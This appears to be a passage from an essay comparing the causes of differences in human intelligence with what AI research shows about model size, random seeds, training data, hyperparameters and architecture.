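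Mutation load also affects what we can infer about AI from human differences. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, criticizes the argument that AI will quickly pass through the range of human intelligence because all human brains are nearly identical. The most intelligent people may have less defective copies of the same brain design, rather than a better design. Grace compares this to a yard of rocket cars, some of which barely move because of a broken part. Repairing one might take an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already done, but that doesn't show how long it would take to invent a rocket car.

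A reader objected that computers might soon become better copies of one design. Grace replied that the best AI is by definition the best that anyone has built, so it would be strange for an excellent design to exist only in broken copies. Experience since then partly supports the reader. DeepMind's Chinchilla beat Gopher, which has the same basic design, mainly because the team balanced parameters and data better. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, training code often contains subtle bugs that do little damage in a small model but ruin a large one. AI developers do have broken copies of good designs, and they spend much of their time finding the faults.

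### Adding or multiplying

We can't tell from IQ scores whether the components of ability add or multiply, because publishers fit the scores to a bell curve either way. Suppose ability depends on ten components, such as memory span and the reliability of synapses, and each person has an equal chance of having a strong version (1.25) or a weak version (0.8) of each. The table compares the results of adding and multiplying the components.

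| Strong components | Ability if they add | Ability if they multiply | IQ in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 8.9 | 0.26 | 72 |
| 5 of 10 | 10.25 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 8 of 10 | 11.6 | 3.81 | 128 |

The person with eight strong components is 13% better than the person with five if the components add, and 3.8 times as good if they multiply. Both rules put people in the same order, and IQ scoring keeps only the order, so each person gets the same IQ score under either rule.

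To tell the two apart, researchers need a measure that has not been fitted to a curve. Multiplication explains Shockley's tenfold gaps more easily, although successful researchers also attract better equipment and colleagues. In the discussion under tickybob's post, niplav suggested using puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark and finding the difficulty at which each person succeeds half the time. Both people and AI systems can attempt these puzzles. The resulting distribution would still depend on how difficulty is measured.

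Whether the components of intelligence add or multiply matters for AI because its abilities are so uneven. Suppose the average person scores 1 on each of ten components, while an AI system scores 1.25 on nine of them and 0.1 on the tenth. If the components add, the system's total is 11.35, compared with 10 for the average person. If they multiply, its ability is only 0.75, compared with 1. In that case, raising the tenth score to 1.25 would make the system more than ten times as capable, and an observer might mistake the repair of one weak component for a sudden leap in intelligence.

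### Noise and extra neurons

Millidge guessed that harmful mutations mainly make signals in the brain noisier. Slightly more errors per step would ruin many long arguments, such as mathematical proofs, but hardly affect a task that takes one step, such as recognizing a cup. Noise would also slow decisions, which fits the finding that people with higher IQs gather evidence faster. But many things besides mutations could make a brain noisy.

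Noise may also help to explain why extra neurons are useful. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked how having 150 billion neurons instead of 100 billion could help someone solve a visual puzzle in a minute. Extra storage seems a poor explanation, because a genius who had never practised would still do better than an ordinary person who had practised on thousands of similar puzzles and so had more patterns in memory.

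Alexander's best guess involves superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is spread across many neurons that also help represent other concepts, so the concepts interfere with one another. With more neurons, the concepts overlap less, and a person could search longer for an answer before noise makes the problem too hard to solve. A friend of Alexander's suggested that a network with more components than it strictly needs can represent a good answer in many different ways, so learning should find one sooner, especially in noisy conditions. Both ideas are plausible for artificial networks, but nobody has tested them by comparing people.

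One reader replied that neurons process information as well as store it, and that a brain with twice as many could in principle simulate two people. A larger brain might be able to do this if it were wired in the best way, but a real one may not learn to.

Another reader pointed out that people's neuron counts differ by perhaps 10 to 15%, whereas AI models that seem as far apart in ability as an able and a less able person differ in size by orders of magnitude. One possible explanation is that most neurons handle the senses and the body, leaving only a small surplus for abstract thought. If those tasks took a fixed number of neurons, equal to 90% of an average brain's, a brain with 8% more neurons than average would have 80% more for abstract thought. But the size of the regions that contain the surplus should then predict intelligence test scores much better than total brain volume does.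 Cox and colleagues found no such region among UK Biobank volunteers.

Others cited people with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, who supposedly have normal intelligence with very little brain tissue. The most famous is a mathematics student with an IQ of 126, known from an anecdote with no published scan. A better-documented patient, a French civil servant, had an IQ of 75. These cases are too poorly documented to show that neurons hardly matter.

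### Wiring, settings and experience

Differences in wiring could act like better or worse AI architectures, giving two brains of the same size very different error rates. Millidge doubted this because large differences in design should be visible on scans, and because designs tend to come in distinct kinds, while IQ varies smoothly. Functional connectivity does predict test scores, but through many weak connections spread across the brain, which looks more like many small adjustments than a different design.

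A reply to *Scaling laws vs individual differences* proposed a version that avoids both objections. AI developers choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the parameters. The brain must have equivalents. For example, how much a synapse strengthens depends on the delay between the pulses of two neurons, and small genetic differences could shift that relationship. These settings vary smoothly and would not show on a scan. Millidge agreed that hyperparameters explain IQ better than architecture does, but noted that large AI models usually tolerate small changes in them. Brains may tolerate such changes less well, because what people learn affects what they choose to learn next.

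A geneticist commenting as walsh suggested that people run nearly the same model on hardware of different quality. If synapses recovered 10% sooner after each use, that might have the same effect as 10% more neurons. This probably overstates the gain, since running faster does not by itself make answers more accurate.

People also differ in experience. One reader described an eight-year-old who thinks about mathematics all the time, and argued that genes can change a person's "training data" by changing what they enjoy. Millidge replied that general ability can be separated from interest in any one field. That is a fair point about narrow skills, but a child who enjoys every kind of hard thinking could improve at all of them. The high heritability of g doesn't rule this out, because twin studies count the effects of a gene that works through curiosity as genetic.

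Data has made a large difference to AI. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* attributes much of the progress of recent years to training text that is closer to the tasks people care about, and cites this as one reason tiny models now outperform much larger ones from a few years ago. If differences in human intelligence have similar causes, they are evidence about how much developers can gain with a fixed amount of compute, rather than about the returns to adding compute.

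### Networks of the same size

Chance events during development may explain some of the remaining differences, and AI researchers can test this directly. If these events matter a great deal, two networks of the same design and size should end up with different abilities when they start from different random parameters.

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a small image-recognition network that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of the test images correctly. To compare their inner workings, the team showed each network 1,000 images and measured how differently it responded to the two images in every pair. In the deepest layers, two networks shared on average only 44% of the variance in these differences, despite their nearly equal accuracy. The networks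 were similar in how they related categories such as cats and ships to one another, but much less similar in how they related individual images within a category.

Language models behave in much the same way. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run started from different random weights and saw the training data in a different order. Accuracy was generally consistent within each size, but two runs of the largest model did clearly worse after sudden spikes in their loss. Even models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Their agreement was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means choosing the same answer about 62% of the time on four-choice questions where chance agreement is 25%.

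Luck seems to affect AI models' scores much less than size does. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the scores of models trained on randomly selected web text had an SD of at most 0.56 percentage points across random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. Models 2.5 times as large scored 3.5 to 4 points higher. If scores rise with the logarithm of size, one SD of luck is equivalent to at most about 15% more parameters. Among people with equal brain volume, one SD of IQ is equivalent to about 50% more brain volume. Each estimate for the models used only three training seeds, so the 15% figure is uncertain, but it is far below 50%.

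*Physics of Language Models* (2025) found some contrary evidence. Benchmark scores varied greatly across eight training runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the data and its order stayed the same. One common benchmark was relatively stable, so some of the variation may come from the tests. Luck in training may affect particular skills more than the average over many skills.

Changing the training data affects performance more than changing the random seed. *ReScraper* (2026) compares a new method for cleaning web text with an earlier one by training a 400-million-parameter model five times on text from each. On a combined benchmark, the worst run on the better text scored 0.148, and the best run on the other text scored 0.145. The averages were more than three standard deviations apart.

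Better methods can make an even larger difference at similar compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched its performance with about a fifth of the training compute, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. By the rough conversion from IQ to brain size and compute, being two SDs more able than someone with the same brain volume is equivalent to a fivefold compute advantage. The human differences that brain size leaves unexplained are therefore much larger than the differences random starts produce, and about as large as the difference between two competing companies' methods.

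Architecture can matter far more than that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that replacing the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, with the transformer had the same effect as multiplying compute by 352. Balancing parameters and data as Chinchilla did was equivalent to a further 3.7-fold increase. The transformer makes better use of extra compute, so its advantage grows with larger training runs. Under Millidge's wiring explanation, some human brains could likewise gain more than others from extra tissue, but human brains vary too little in size to show whether they do.
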